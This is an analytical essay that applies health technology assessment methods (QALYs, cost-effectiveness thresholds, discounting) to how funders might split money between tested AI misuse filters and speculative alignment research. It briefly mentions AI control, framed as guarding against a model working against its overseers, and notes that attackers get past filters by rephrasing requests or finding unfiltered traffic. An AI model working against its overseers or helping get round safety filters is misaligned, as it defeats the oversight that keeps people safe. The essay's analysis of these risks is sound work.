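# Using health technology assessment to divide funding between tested AI safeguards and speculative safety research

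## The funding choice and how health technology assessment works

AI safety is the work of preventing artificial intelligence systems from causing serious harm. Foundations, governments and AI companies pay for it, but none of them can fund everything. A foundation with $20 million left in its budget might have to choose between two proposals. The first would extend a filter that stops chatbots from helping people make biological weapons. Testers have already measured how often it catches dangerous requests on the models people use now. The second would pay a group of mathematicians for several years to look for a guarantee that a particular way of training AI produces safe behaviour, even in systems far more capable than today's. They may spend the $20 million without finding one.

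Health systems have regularly chosen between proven and promising treatments for decades. Health technology assessment (HTA) is the set of methods and procedures they use to decide which treatments to pay for, given the evidence, the cost and a limited budget. "Technology" here includes screening programmes, surgery and public health policies as well as drugs and devices.

The filter in the foundation's choice is a near-term safeguard, meaning that it reduces harm from AI systems in use today and someone has measured its effect in some way. The mathematicians would be doing speculative research, which aims to make future, far more capable AI systems safe, but nobody can yet measure its chance of success. Such research is usually about transformative AI, meaning AI capable enough to change society as much as the industrial revolution did.

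Most real projects fall between the filter and the mathematicians' work. AI control, for instance, is a set of techniques for keeping a model from doing damage even if it is working against its overseers. Researchers can test these techniques on present models, but much of their value would come from using them on models that do not exist yet. The two labels are ends of a spectrum, and funders and grantees will often disagree about where a project falls on it.

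### Who is paying, and how much

Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, is a grantmaker whose money has come mostly from the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. According to its *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026), it committed $168 million to technical AI safety, security and fieldbuilding (bringing new people and organisations into the field) in 2024, and $351 million in 2025. It was on track to commit more than $1 billion in 2026, including $352 million in August alone. Smith's *Coefficient Giving’s CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom* (2026) reported that its giving to all causes was on track to reach about $2 billion that year, so roughly half now goes to AI safety. The AI total includes both tested measures and open-ended research but doesn't show how much goes to each.

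The OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that holds a large stake in OpenAI, runs a programme called AI Resilience. In *Resilience in the age of AI*, Zaremba described more than $130 million in grants that the Foundation was then finalising. The programme starts with four areas: engineered pandemics, cybersecurity, the safety of AI models, and AI's effects on young people. Zaremba picked them because they combine "large, near-term risks and immediate impact". That puts the programme towards the near-term end, but a near-term risk may not yet have a safeguard ready to use. The work on young people, for example, will begin with research into those effects, so there is no measured remedy to scale up yet.

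The OpenAI Foundation expected to invest at least $1 billion within a year across all its programmes, which include disease research and jobs. This was an early part of a $25 billion commitment to curing diseases and AI resilience. The foundation seems to be keeping to that plan. In early December 2026, TMTPost's *OpenAI非营利基金会资产达1670亿美元，成为美国资产规模最大的慈善机构* (2026) reported that it had approved $1 billion in grant commitments over the previous eight months and had already paid out several hundred million dollars.

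Government grant programmes look small by comparison. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) runs the Alignment Project, which funds outside research into making AI systems do what people intend. UK AISI's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research* announced the first 60 grants and put the total funding at £27 million. Some of the project's money comes from industry, with OpenAI committing $7.5 million in *Advancing independent research on AI alignment*.

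The main unknown in AI safety funding is how much the AI companies spend internally. OpenAI says it invests "heavily" in alignment and safety research, but that doesn't specify an amount. The companies' outside grants are easier to see, and they are modest. The AI Safety Fund, which Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI support together with philanthropic partners, has a little over $10 million, according to the Frontier Model Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees*. Sums like these are a poor guide to internal budgets, which pay for research staff and computing power and could easily be many times larger.

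Much more money may be coming. In May 2026 Nan Ransohoff, of the payments company Stripe, estimated that stock market listings by Anthropic and OpenAI would create about $370 billion in new philanthropic assets. Alexander Berger, Coefficient's chief executive, told Smith that if the new donors spend 10% of their assets a year, as Ransohoff assumed, they will give "$40-ish billion" a year, or four to five times what the Gates Foundation spends. People in the field now quote this figure, which covers giving to every cause, not just AI safety.

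The estimate is also very uncertain. Berger himself warned in Asterisk's *What should we do about all this AI money?* that the range of outcomes is much wider than a single figure suggests, because it depends on the value of two volatile companies and on how fast their owners give. In the same conversation, Rob Reich, a political theorist at Stanford, pointed out that in earlier waves of new wealth the rich gave away only 1% to 1.5% of their wealth a year. On $400 billion, that would be $4 billion to $6 billion a year. Reich also thought the estimate could be too low, because donors who expect AI to bring general abundance within ten or twenty years have a reason to spend their money before then.

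The OpenAI Foundation's spending is an early check on these rates, since Berger counts about half the expected money as the Foundation's. Its stake in OpenAI was worth about $167 billion at the end of 2025, and it gave out about $41 million that year, according to a New York Times report quoted in Slashdot's *OpenAI's Nonprofit Becomes Largest US Charity, With $167 Billion* (2026). Commitments of $1 billion in eight months come to a little under 1% of that stake a year. So far, that is much closer to Reich's historical rate than to Ransohoff's 10%, although the Foundation is still hiring and may well give faster.

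Anthropic listed on 19 November 2026 at a value of $1.5 trillion (AP, *Anthropic begins trading as a $1.5 trillion company in the biggest IPO*, 2026). That meets one of the two conditions behind the estimate, but the shares can lose value. In *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking*, Chen (2026) asked how likely the leading AI companies are to lose about 80% of their value within two years, and one person he consulted would have guessed a chance above 10%. Chen suspects that several major funders of AI safety are heavily exposed to such a fall. Such exposure also gives funders a financial interest in the companies whose risks they pay people to study.

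### Resolution, a large speculative bet

In July 2026 Resolution, a nonprofit founded the month before, announced a $160 million grant from Coefficient. Pirate Wires' *Resolution lands $160M commitment* (2026) quoted Berger calling it "our biggest AI technical safety grant yet". The grant was nearly as much as Coefficient committed to the entire field in 2024. Resolution's *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving* gives the terms as $108 million outright and $52 million conditional on hiring and computing needs. The process took six weeks from first conversation to confirmation.

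Resolution's founders come from AISI's alignment team and from Timaeus, a research group that applies singular learning theory, a branch of mathematics, to AI. They start from a gap in how AI companies check their models. A company can watch how a model behaves in training and in tests. Good behaviour there is some evidence about how the model will behave on long tasks in the world, but it gives little reason to trust a system more capable than the people testing it. Resolution wants principled reasons to expect good behaviour to carry over, and wants them before anyone trains a superintelligence, an AI far beyond human ability.

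One route is a better scientific understanding of how neural networks learn. Another is an asymptotic guarantee, which is a proof that a training method's chance of producing unsafe behaviour falls to a tolerably low level once quantities such as training time and data are large enough. Such proofs exist for some simpler learning algorithms but not for neural networks. Resolution aims to prove results under simplifying assumptions and then bring real training as close to those assumptions as it can, rather than supply the missing proofs. A theorem could therefore be correct but give no protection if the real system does not satisfy its conditions.

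Resolution's founders describe their plan as a portfolio of bets, "all of which could fail", and say they know of no single approach that is highly likely to work. They intend to have AI models do much of the research, and they are not confident that this will work in time either. The programme may yield nothing, but it could be useful even if it falls well short of its goal. A better theory of learning might improve how companies train their next models. The research might also find obstacles that show alignment to be hard. Resolution counts that as a result, and it could be very valuable if developers or governments acted on it.

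### How a health system decides

An assessment starts with a decision question narrow enough to answer, such as whether the health service should pay for a new injection, on top of present care, for adults with severe asthma that inhalers no longer control. The question specifies the patients, the treatment, the outcomes that count and, above all, the comparison. Analysts ask how much the injection adds to the care patients would get anyway, rather than whether it is better than nothing, and how much more it costs.

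To compare an asthma injection with a hip replacement, analysts need a common unit of benefit. The usual one is the quality-adjusted life year, or QALY, which is one year of life in full health. Analysts give each state of health a weight, with 1 for full health and 0 for being dead, and multiply the weight by the time a patient spends in that state. Ten years at a weight of 0.7 come to 7 QALYs. A treatment that raised the weight to 0.8 for the same ten years would add 1 QALY, and so would one that added a year in full health. The weights generally come from surveys. In one common method, researchers ask people how many years in full health they would accept in exchange for ten years with a given condition. An answer of seven gives the condition a weight of 0.7.

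Dividing the extra cost by the extra QALYs gives the cost per QALY. The payer compares it with a threshold, the highest price per QALY it will accept. A more convenient form of the same comparison is net benefit:

**net benefit = extra QALYs − (extra cost ÷ threshold)**

The second term converts money into QALYs. At a threshold of $50,000 per QALY, spending $50,000 on one patient is justified only if that patient gains at least one QALY, because the same money could in principle have bought a QALY for someone else. The table applies the formula to three hypothetical drugs, each compared with current care.

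| Drug | Extra cost per patient | Extra QALYs | Cost per QALY | Net benefit in QALYs |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | $5,000 | 0.2 | $25,000 | 0.1 |
| B | $30,000 | 0.8 | $37,500 | 0.2 |
| C | −$10,000 | −0.1 | $100,000 | 0.1 |

Drug A has the lowest cost per QALY, but if a patient can take only one of the three, the payer should choose B, which provides the most health after subtracting the health its cost could buy elsewhere. The ratio can mislead for a drug like C, which is slightly worse than present care and much cheaper. C's $100,000 is what the payer saves for each QALY lost, so a higher ratio is better for C, while a higher net benefit is better for any drug.

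Net benefit is also easy to calculate when a drug's effect is uncertain. Suppose the 0.8 QALYs for drug B is the average of two equally likely possibilities, that the drug gives every patient 1.6 QALYs or that it does nothing. Its cost is worth 0.6 QALYs either way, so its net benefit is either 1.0 or −0.6, and the average is still 0.2. Based on the average alone, the payer should buy the drug. But there is an even chance that the payer will lose 0.6 QALYs on every patient treated, and a good trial could show whether the drug works.

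These numbers are only as reliable as the studies behind them, so much of HTA is assessing evidence. Analysts collect the trials, check how well they were run, and ask whether the results apply to the patients being considered. Trials are often short and may measure a stand-in for what matters, such as blood pressure instead of strokes. The analysts then build a model to project the results over patients' lives, and report how much the answer changes when they vary the model's assumptions.

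A committee then appraises the case. *Beyond Cost-Effectiveness* (2023), from the think tank Center for Global Development, describes this stage as a careful discussion in which members review the evidence and try to reach a consensus. Cost per QALY is central, but committees may also consider who benefits, how much a treatment protects families from ruinous bills, how novel it is, and what patients tell them. Manufacturers, universities and patient groups take part.

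### From treatments to AI safety

CGD's piece compares HTA with effective altruism, a movement that tries to use evidence to do the most good with a given sum. The comparison covers global health rather than AI safety, but it discusses Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), which later backed Resolution. In 2023 Open Philanthropy's method was "hits-based", like venture capital, accepting many failures in order to find one very large success. CGD found no formal stage of independent appraisal in effective altruist grantmaking and suggested that funders try HTA-like procedures. Coefficient has since moved towards faster grantmaking, and says a typical grant now needs active sign-off from only one person besides the lead investigator.

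Effective altruists already do a great deal of cost-effectiveness analysis, but HTA can add a disciplined way to handle cases where the evidence is uneven. The opening choice shows the difficulty. Suppose, with invented numbers again, that the foundation measures benefit in serious incidents prevented and will pay up to $100,000 for each. Its $20 million must then prevent 200 incidents to be worth spending. If the filter prevents 300, its net benefit is 100 incidents. The mathematicians' work prevents the equivalent of 100,000 incidents if it succeeds and none if it fails. If its probability of success is p, its expected net benefit is 100,000p − 200, which equals the filter's 100 when p is 0.3%.

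So the research is the better buy if its chance of success is 1%, and the worse buy if it is 0.1%. Nobody can tell from a research proposal which of those is right. The benefit of success is just as uncertain, and if success would prevent 10,000 incidents, the break-even chance rises to 3%. The formula still works, but the whole disagreement is now about two inputs that a health economist would normally take from trials and an AI safety funder has to estimate by judgment.

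A more basic objection to the analogy is that HTA agencies assess drugs that already exist and have usually been through years of laboratory work and trials. Resolution is more like the laboratory work at the start of that process, which health systems mostly leave to other funding bodies with other methods. This limits how far the standard procedure can carry over. The objection applies less to the three questions behind the procedure, which any funder with a finite budget has to answer somehow: what the funder gives up, how good the evidence is, and whether it is worth learning more before choosing.

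A grant can take people as well as money away from other work. Coefficient Giving says staff time is the main limit on its impact, and Resolution acknowledges that experienced researchers are scarce and that it may be recruiting the same people as other new organisations. If a grant draws ten of the best theorists away from other work, its dollar amount doesn't include the loss of that work, just as the price of a new operation doesn't include the care its surgeons would have given other patients.

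The filter has clearly stronger evidence behind it, but the gap is smaller than it first appears. Its testers measured how many dangerous requests it blocks, but the foundation cares about how many attacks it prevents, and a determined attacker may rephrase the request or turn to another model. The figure of 300 incidents in the example is therefore also partly a guess, though it is based on some data.

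Whether the foundation should gather more evidence before deciding depends on what it could learn, how soon, and whether the answer could change its decision. A six-month test of the filter against skilled attackers might cut the estimate from 300 to 50, which would make the filter's net benefit negative. No six-month study will show whether the mathematicians will succeed, but a smaller first grant might show whether they can recruit the people they need and prove anything.

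## Opportunity cost and the price of a unit of benefit

The foundation in the earlier example would pay up to $100,000 to prevent a serious incident. If it would pay only $50,000, its $20 million would have to prevent 400 incidents, and the filter, which prevents 300, would no longer be worth buying. The decision depends heavily on this threshold, so the foundation needs a way to choose it.

Health economists can price a unit of benefit in two ways. One is willingness to pay, which is the amount society would pay for the unit. The other is based on opportunity cost, which is the benefit the same money would produce if the payer spent it on something else. The resulting prices can differ several-fold, and people often use one where they need the other.

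The UK government uses both a willingness-to-pay value and an opportunity cost for a quality-adjusted life year (QALY). The Department of Health and Social Care's *2026 Statutory Scheme for Branded Medicines* (2026) puts society's willingness to pay at £70,000 per QALY, based on what people will pay to avoid risks of death. It puts the opportunity cost at £15,000 per QALY, meaning that the National Health Service (NHS) loses about one QALY elsewhere for every £15,000 taken out of its budget.

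The department gives an example of how the two fit together. Suppose a project costs the NHS £15 million and gives patients 1,200 QALYs. The same £15 million would have produced 1,000 QALYs elsewhere in the NHS, so the net gain is 200 QALYs. Society values each QALY at £70,000, which makes the project worth £14 million.

Now suppose the project gives patients only 300 QALYs. An analyst who used willingness to pay alone would value them at £21 million, more than the £15 million cost, and approve the project. But the NHS would give up 1,000 QALYs to get 300. With a fixed budget, willingness to pay can't show whether a project is worth funding, because it leaves out what the NHS could otherwise have done with the money.

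Willingness to pay is the right price when the cost doesn't come out of a fixed health budget. According to the Regulatory Policy Committee's *How should government choose between different life saving policy options* (2025), the department valued a QALY at £70,000 when it considered raising the legal age for buying tobacco. It therefore valued the health gains of roughly 6,000 QALYs at £417 million, which it could compare with the policy's costs.

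### What the NHS gives up

The National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE) decides which new medicines the NHS in England should pay for. In April 2026 NICE raised the threshold in its standard appraisals of new treatments to £25,000 to £35,000 per quality-adjusted life year (QALY), from a range of £20,000 to £30,000 that had applied for more than twenty years. Treatments for ultra-rare diseases have a separate range of £100,000 to £300,000. NICE recommends about 70 treatments a year, and it expects the higher threshold to add three to five.

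NICE's manual describes the threshold as an opportunity cost. But *Politicised Changes to the NICE Threshold Risk Making Cost-Effectiveness Analysis Performative* (Vallejo-Torres, Edney and colleagues, 2026) points out that the original range came from committee judgement, partly because nobody had yet measured what the NHS gives up when it buys a new drug.

Claxton, Martin and colleagues (2015), a team led from the University of York, later estimated this opportunity cost in *Methods for the estimation of the ... cost-effectiveness threshold*. They used differences in funding between local health bodies in England to estimate how a change in the total budget altered spending in 23 disease areas, and how that spending altered deaths from those diseases. They then converted the deaths into years of life, and the years of life into QALYs.

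Their central estimate was £12,936 per QALY. They gave an 89% probability that the true figure was below £20,000 and 97% that it was below £30,000. They also thought the estimate was more likely to be too high than too low. The department's £15,000 is a rounded version of this estimate.

*Avoiding opportunity cost neglect in cost-effectiveness analysis for health technology assessment* calculates that £10 million of NHS spending produces 773 QALYs at the York estimate of £12,936 per QALY. A new drug priced at £35,000 per QALY, the top of NICE's current range, produces 286 QALYs for the same money. If the York estimate is right, spending the £10 million on that drug means other patients lose 487 more QALYs than its recipients gain.

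OHE (2015), a health economics research organisation, argued that the York team had relied on many strong assumptions because data were scarce. Later estimates have mostly been as low or lower, and Zamora and Towse (2022) list two, of £5,000 to £15,000 and £5,000 to £10,000. But those studies share several authors and much of their method with the original, so their agreement is weaker support than it looks. Even so, the NHS's true figure would have to be about twice the York estimate to reach the bottom of NICE's range.

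The government agreed to the increase as part of a trade deal with the United States, not because of any of this evidence. The United States wanted the UK to pay more for medicines. Vallejo-Torres and colleagues think this defeats the purpose of cost-effectiveness analysis, since NICE now compares carefully estimated benefits with a negotiated number. OHE's *NICE's new cost-effectiveness threshold* is more favourable. It argues that ministers arguably should set the threshold, because the figure ought to reflect what society wants, including investment in new drugs, but it asks for a clearer process and better evidence. *Time to emphasise the economics in health economics*, from the drug industry's association, the ABPI, goes further and argues that a single threshold can reflect both efficient NHS spending and the government's willingness to pay.

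Ministers are entitled to decide that new medicines are worth more than £15,000 per QALY, but that decision doesn't change what the NHS could have done with the money. One threshold can reflect both the value ministers place on a QALY and what the NHS pays to gain one elsewhere only if the government also increases the NHS budget until the last £35,000 spent buys just one QALY. Otherwise, a higher threshold means that the NHS buys more new drugs with money it would have spent on other care.

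### Jones's model of what society should pay

The best-known calculation of willingness to pay in AI safety is in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.’s Existential Risk?*, where Jones (2025) asks what share of its income the United States should spend on lowering the chance that AI kills everyone. US agencies value a life at around $10 million when they set safety rules. At that value, avoiding a 1% chance of death is worth $100,000 to each person, which is more than a year of US GDP per head. For comparison, Jones notes that the United States gave up about 4% of GDP in response to Covid-19, which had a mortality rate of roughly 0.3%, although he doesn't claim that this was the right amount.

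His model has one typical person, who divides income *y* between consumption *c* and spending on risk reduction *x*. At the end of a period, which is ten years in the main case, everyone dies with probability δ, and δ falls as *x* rises. People who survive enjoy the rest of their lives, which have value *V*. The person should keep spending until the last dollar does as much good by lowering the risk as it would have done in consumption. Jones rearranges this condition into:

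**s/(1 − s) = effectiveness × risk × value of life**

Here *s* is the share of income that goes to reducing the risk. Effectiveness is the percentage by which the risk falls when spending rises by 1%. The value of life, *V*, is measured in years of consumption. Since the average American consumes about $56,000 a year, a life valued at $10 million is worth about 180 years of consumption.

For a rough lower bound, Jones assumes that 1% more spending reduces the risk by 0.01%, and that the risk is 1%:

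**0.01 × 1% × 180 = 1.8%**

That makes *s* about 1.8% of GDP. The full model gives a much larger figure, 15.8% of GDP every year for ten years. In its main case, half of the 1% risk is avoidable in principle, and spending one year's GDP would remove half of that avoidable part. At the optimum, a 1% rise in spending reduces the risk by 0.275% rather than 0.01%, which accounts for most of the difference. The optimal spending lowers the risk from 1% to 0.67%.

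Nobody knows the right inputs, so Jones ran the model ten million times, varying the risk from 0 to 2%, the avoidable share from 0 to 100%, and the value of a life from $5 million to $15 million. Optimal spending averaged 8.1% of GDP, but it was zero in 33.1% of the runs.

Spending nothing is best when the risk is very small or when money does little to reduce it. Jones gives an approximate test, which is that the country should spend nothing if

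**ξ × T × WTP < 1**

In this test, ξ is the share of the avoidable risk that spending one year's GDP would remove, *T* is the number of years of spending, and WTP is the value of removing all the avoidable risk, measured in years of GDP. The main case gives 0.5 × 10 × 0.6 = 3, which is above 1, so spending is worthwhile. If the initial risk were 0.1% instead of 1%, the result would be 0.3 and the best budget would be zero. The result would also fall below 1 if the spending were one fifth as effective.

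Jones published a later version as a chapter of *The Economics of Transformative AI*, with the same main findings in its abstract. In January 2026 he told Gilson (2026) that the US should spend at least 1% of GDP, or more than $310 billion a year.

There seems to be a problem with these percentages, however. Jones's slides from August 2025 summarise the main case as spending a year's GDP, about $85,000 per person, to cut the risk from 1% to 0.75%. At the main case's value of $10 million per life, that reduction of 0.25 percentage points is worth only $25,000 per person, so the recommended spending would cost more than it is worth.

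The likely cause is a mismatch in the time units. The model counts the risk reduction from ten years of spending, but it measures the value of life against the consumption lost in one year. Counting all ten years of cost removes *T* from the test for zero spending. The main case then gives 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.3, and the best budget is zero. The rough estimate would fall from 1.8% to 0.18% of GDP, which is still about $56 billion a year for the US. (It stays above zero because the rough version assumes that the first dollars are far more effective than they are in the full model.)

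A very large budget could still be justified, but only if the risk is higher. Jones cites a survey of more than 2,500 AI researchers whose median estimate of existential risk was 5% or 10%, depending on the question. If the risk is 5%, the other main-case inputs stay the same, and all ten years of cost are counted, the best budget is about 8% of GDP a year.

### Why a high total doesn't help to choose a grant

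Even if the total is correct and society should spend hundreds of billions of dollars a year on reducing AI risk, the foundation still wouldn't know whether to fund the filter or the mathematicians. Jones's model has one number for the effectiveness of all spending on AI risk, so it doesn't distinguish filters from mathematical research, or good grants from useless ones. Jones ends his slides by asking which ways of reducing the risk are effective, and someone has to answer that before the money can do much good.

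A willingness-to-pay threshold would approve almost any grant that does some good. Grantmakers often measure reductions in catastrophic risk in basis points, or hundredths of a percentage point. At $10 million per life, each American should be willing to pay $1,000 for a one-basis-point reduction, or about $340 billion for the whole country.

Take a $20 million research grant that would reduce extinction risk by a tenth of a basis point. Society would value that reduction at $34 billion, so the grant looks like an extraordinary bargain. But suppose the foundation could use its money to buy basis points elsewhere for $27 million each. The net benefit formula, with basis points in place of QALYs, gives

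**0.1 − ($20 million ÷ $27 million) = −0.64 basis points**

The foundation should turn down the grant, even though it would be an excellent use of $20 million that would otherwise be spent on ordinary consumption.

The same issue came up on the Effective Altruism Forum, where Impatient_Longtermist (2025) summarised Jones's paper in *AI safety remains underfunded by more than 3 OOMs* (orders of magnitude, or factors of ten). One commenter objected that some global health charities save a life for about $5,000, roughly 1/2,000 of Jones's $10 million. Impatient_Longtermist replied that Jones was writing for policymakers, who already use the $10 million figure. A government deciding how much of the nation's income to spend on AI risk can reasonably use the price it uses for road safety. But a donor who could give to those charities instead should use their much lower price.

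### Sempere's prices for a basis point

A funder that has already decided to spend its money on existential risk needs yet another price, the cost of reducing that risk by one basis point through the best projects it could fund. Nuño Sempere (2026) tried to estimate this in *Thresholds for funding existential risk interventions*. He posted it in July 2026 but had done the work several years earlier for SoGive, which advises donors.

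Sempere thinks confusion about thresholds has led people to overvalue projects aimed at the long-term future. He compares the mistake to overpaying for headphones. He once estimated that good headphones were worth at least $6,000 to him because they improved his mood and his work. But he could buy excellent ones for less than $500, so paying $6,000 would have been foolish. Likewise, a funder might value a basis point at billions of dollars but would still waste money by paying more than the going rate.

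Sempere's lowest threshold is about $5.4 million per basis point of existential risk. He assumed that funders had $3 billion to $15 billion for reducing this risk, and that the total risk was 7% to 30% over roughly the next hundred years. Funders should be glad to spend all of that money if it would remove the risk completely, so dividing the money by the risk gives a price per basis point. Sempere would enthusiastically fund any project that reduces risk for less than that price. Using the midpoints of his ranges, $9 billion divided by 1,850 basis points is $4.9 million, close to the average from his full calculation.

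His ceiling is about $3 billion per basis point. He based it on the largest project humanity could realistically organise, with 10 million to 100 million people working for 5 to 50 years at wages of $20,000 to $200,000. If a project that size reduced the risk from 100% to zero, each of the 10,000 basis points would cost about $3 billion. He would reject anything more expensive, because it could not solve the problem even with the whole world's help.

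His estimate for technical AI safety research falls between these two, at $1.8 million to $1.25 billion per basis point, with a median of about $27 million. He guessed that the field had reduced existential risk by 0.01% to 2% in total, and divided the field's cost by that reduction. To calculate the cost, he assumed 300 to 10,000 people at $70,000 to $150,000 a year for three to seven years.

Because the range is so wide, the result depends on how a funder averages it. Sempere's average cost per basis point is about $94 billion, because a few scenarios in which research achieves almost nothing raise it enormously. But for a funder with a fixed sum who wants to maximise the expected reduction in risk, the relevant figure is the average reduction per dollar. That is 0.136 basis points per million dollars, or about $7 million per basis point. The same guesses can therefore make technical research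 look terrible or nearly good enough to fund enthusiastically.

All of these prices come from judgement. The York team could compare deaths in places that spent different amounts on health, but there are no separate worlds in which to compare different amounts of AI safety spending, and nobody has observed the outcome that matters. SoGive's own editors suspected that the field's workers cost more than Sempere assumed, and that the field might also have reduced the risk by more. Sempere also considered that the field might have done harm by drawing attention to powerful AI and encouraging more companies to build it.

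His research figure is also a weak measure of opportunity cost because it averages over everything the field has done. A funder needs to know the effect of the next dollar, which can be quite different. In the NHS, for instance, *Beyond the Margin* puts the average cost of a QALY at £30,300 to £44,150, more than twice the York team's estimate for an additional QALY. Sempere expected the best training programmes for safety researchers to do at least as well as the field's average, but he had no way to measure this.

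### How larger budgets change the prices

Sempere's figure of $5.4 million depends on how much money funders have. He assumed that Open Philanthropy had around $10 billion and that only part of it would go to existential risk. As the previous section described, stock market listings by AI companies could create about $370 billion in new philanthropic assets. If a tenth of that went to reducing existential risk, funders would have about $46 billion for it instead of $9 billion. Dividing by the same 1,850 basis points gives about $25 million per basis point, five times the old price.

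That would raise the price at which funders should be enthusiastic to near Sempere's median for technical research. Grants that looked mediocre when he did the calculation could now be good value. If the shares behind the new money lost 80% of their value, the price would fall back to about $9 million.

The research price would probably rise too, because funders with more money would run out of the cheapest projects and have to fund worse ones. Sempere noted that a single new billionaire could pay for all plausible technical research, in which case his benchmark would need updating or discarding. The $3 billion ceiling wouldn't change, since it depends on the world's workforce and wages rather than on philanthropists' wealth.

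Coefficient Giving's $160 million grant to Resolution would have to reduce existential risk by about 30 basis points to meet Sempere's original threshold of $5.4 million per basis point. At $25 million per basis point, it would need a reduction of only about 6 basis points, and at the ceiling, about a twentieth of one. Someone could therefore defend or attack the same grant by choosing among thresholds from the same page, so a funder should state its threshold before it looks at the proposals.

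### Turning a basis point into lives and QALYs

To compare these prices with anything in health care, a funder has to convert basis points into QALYs. For people alive today, the calculation is:

**QALYs = reduction in probability × people who would die × years each would lose × quality of those years**

If the catastrophe would kill all of the world's roughly 8 billion people, reducing its probability by one basis point, or 0.0001, saves 800,000 lives on average. If each person would otherwise have lived 40 more years with an average quality weight of 0.8, each life saved adds 32 QALYs, and the one-basis-point reduction gains 25.6 million QALYs on average.

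| Sempere's threshold | Cost per basis point | Cost per life | Cost per QALY |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Fund enthusiastically | $5.4 million | $7 | $0.21 |
| Technical research, median | $27 million | $34 | $1.05 |
| Technical research, high end | $1.25 billion | $1,560 | $49 |
| Ceiling | $3 billion | $3,750 | $117 |

Even at the ceiling, reducing existential risk saves a life for less than the $5,000 that the most effective global health charities need. That could be right, since even a small reduction in the probability of a catastrophe that kills everyone is worth a lot. But a cost of $7 per life also gives a funder reason to doubt the inputs. The charities' figure is based on trials of malaria nets and similar measures, whereas Sempere's is based on guesses about how much the risk has changed. Some people also object in principle to multiplying huge benefits by tiny probabilities.

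The conversion also depends on whose lives are counted. A British government that counted only the UK's roughly 69 million people would get 6,900 lives per basis point, or about 220,000 QALYs. It should then pay up to £3.3 billion for one basis point at the NHS's opportunity cost of £15,000 per QALY, or up to about £15 billion at society's willingness to pay of £70,000 per QALY.

The value of reducing a catastrophe's probability also depends on how many people it would kill. If an event would kill a tenth of the population, a one basis point reduction in its probability is worth a tenth as many QALYs as the same reduction for an event that would kill everyone, at least for people alive today. A funder comparing two projects that would each reduce risk by one basis point therefore needs to know which catastrophe each project addresses.

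### Discounting and future generations

Most health agencies discount future benefits, so a QALY next year counts for slightly less than a QALY now. At an annual rate *r*, a benefit that arrives in *t* years counts for 1/(1 + *r*)^*t* of its full value. The UK health department discounts health at 1.5% a year and money at 3.5%. A hundred QALYs gained in ten years count as 86 today at the lower rate and 71 at the higher one.

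People tend to prefer benefits sooner, which is one reason to discount later ones. They also expect to be richer later, so an extra pound will matter less to them. This is the main reason the discount rate is higher for money than for health. A future benefit might also never arrive, because something else could go wrong first. Jones's model uses a discount factor of 0.99 a year, and he points out that it can include the chance of dying in some other catastrophe.

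The choice of discount rate doesn't make a huge difference over ten or twenty years. If the catastrophe happened in ten years, each person would lose 30 years of life instead of 40. Reducing the risk by one basis point would then be worth about 19 million QALYs to people alive today without discounting, 13 million at 1.5%, and 8 million at 3.5%. This roughly twofold difference is small compared with the uncertainty in Sempere's prices.

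The rate becomes decisive once the calculation includes future generations, because extinction would also prevent them from existing. Suppose that without extinction the population would stay at 8 billion, with the same average quality of life. Each year would then contain 6.4 billion QALYs, and reducing extinction risk by one basis point would save an expected 640,000 of them. The table adds up these yearly gains, starting ten years from now.

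| Discount rate per year | People alive today | Everyone for 1,000 years | Everyone for a million years |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0% | 19 million | 640 million | 640 billion |
| 1% | 15 million | 58 million | 58 million |
| 1.5% | 13 million | 37 million | 37 million |
| 3.5% | 8 million | 13 million | 13 million |

With no discounting, nearly all the value of a basis point lies in the distant future, and the result depends almost entirely on how long humanity would last. At a discount rate of 1.5%, counting future generations less than triples the total, and benefits after the first few centuries add very little. A QALY 200 years from now is worth about a twentieth of a QALY today at 1.5%, and about a thousandth at 3.5%.

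Whether those rates make sense over centuries is a moral question as much as an economic one. An agency that discounts a patient's future health is trading off benefits within one life, or at least among people who are alive together. Discounting the health of someone born in 2226 treats it as less important because of their date of birth, which many philosophers think is indefensible. But even a funder who agrees with them should allow for the chance that humanity dies out for some other reason. If that chance is 0.1% a year, it works like a discount rate of 0.1%, and one basis point is worth about 630 million QALYs, a thousandth of the figure for a guaranteed million years.

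People also disagree about whether preventing someone from existing is a loss in the way that killing a living person is. A funder that thinks it isn't should use the first column of the table, whatever its discount rate.

Jones leaves future generations out of his main case because he wants to show that a purely selfish argument supports spending. When he includes one future generation as large as the present one, and assumes that each of its members has twice as much life ahead as the average American today, the value of avoiding extinction triples. The best budget rises less, from 15.8% to 29.5% of GDP, because each further dollar reduces the risk by less and takes away consumption that people miss more.

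Counting future generations can change how two grants rank only if the grants prevent different kinds of harm. If both reduce the risk of extinction, counting future people multiplies their value by the same amount. But many near-term safeguards mainly prevent disasters that humanity would recover from, while much speculative research aims to prevent extinction.

Suppose the foundation's filter would reduce the chance of an engineered pandemic that kills 100 million people ten years from now by 0.1 percentage points. That saves 100,000 lives on average. The $20 million research grant described above, which reduces extinction risk by 0.001 percentage points, saves 80,000. If the foundation counts only people alive today, the filter is the better buy at any discount rate. If it also counts future generations, and the population would recover fully from the pandemic, the research is about 25%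 better at a discount rate of 3.5% and more than twice as good at 1.5%. With no discounting and a thousand-year future, the research is about 27 times as good.

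## How good the evidence for near-term safeguards is

The last comparison assumed that the foundation's filter would cut the chance of an engineered pandemic by 0.1 percentage points. No test of a filter produces such an estimate, because testers only count the requests it blocks.

An HTA reviewer would ask exactly what tests have proved about the near-term safeguards that funders often describe as proven, especially when comparing them with theoretical research. Health economists distinguish efficacy, how well a treatment works under the controlled conditions of a trial, from effectiveness, how well it works in ordinary use. For example, fewer than one in 100 women who take the contraceptive pill exactly as directed become pregnant within a year, but about seven in 100 do in ordinary use, mostly because people miss pills.

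The gap between performance in tests and in use can be much larger for a safeguard than for a drug, because attackers look for traffic the safeguard misses. A patient who misses one pill in a hundred loses little protection, but a filter that doesn't run on 1% of a company's traffic does nothing to stop an attacker who finds that 1%.

### From blocked requests to harm prevented

In the first example, the foundation's filter prevented 300 serious incidents. An estimate like that needs at least four numbers:

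**incidents prevented = incidents without the filter × share that go through a filtered model × share blocked × share of blocked attackers who give up**

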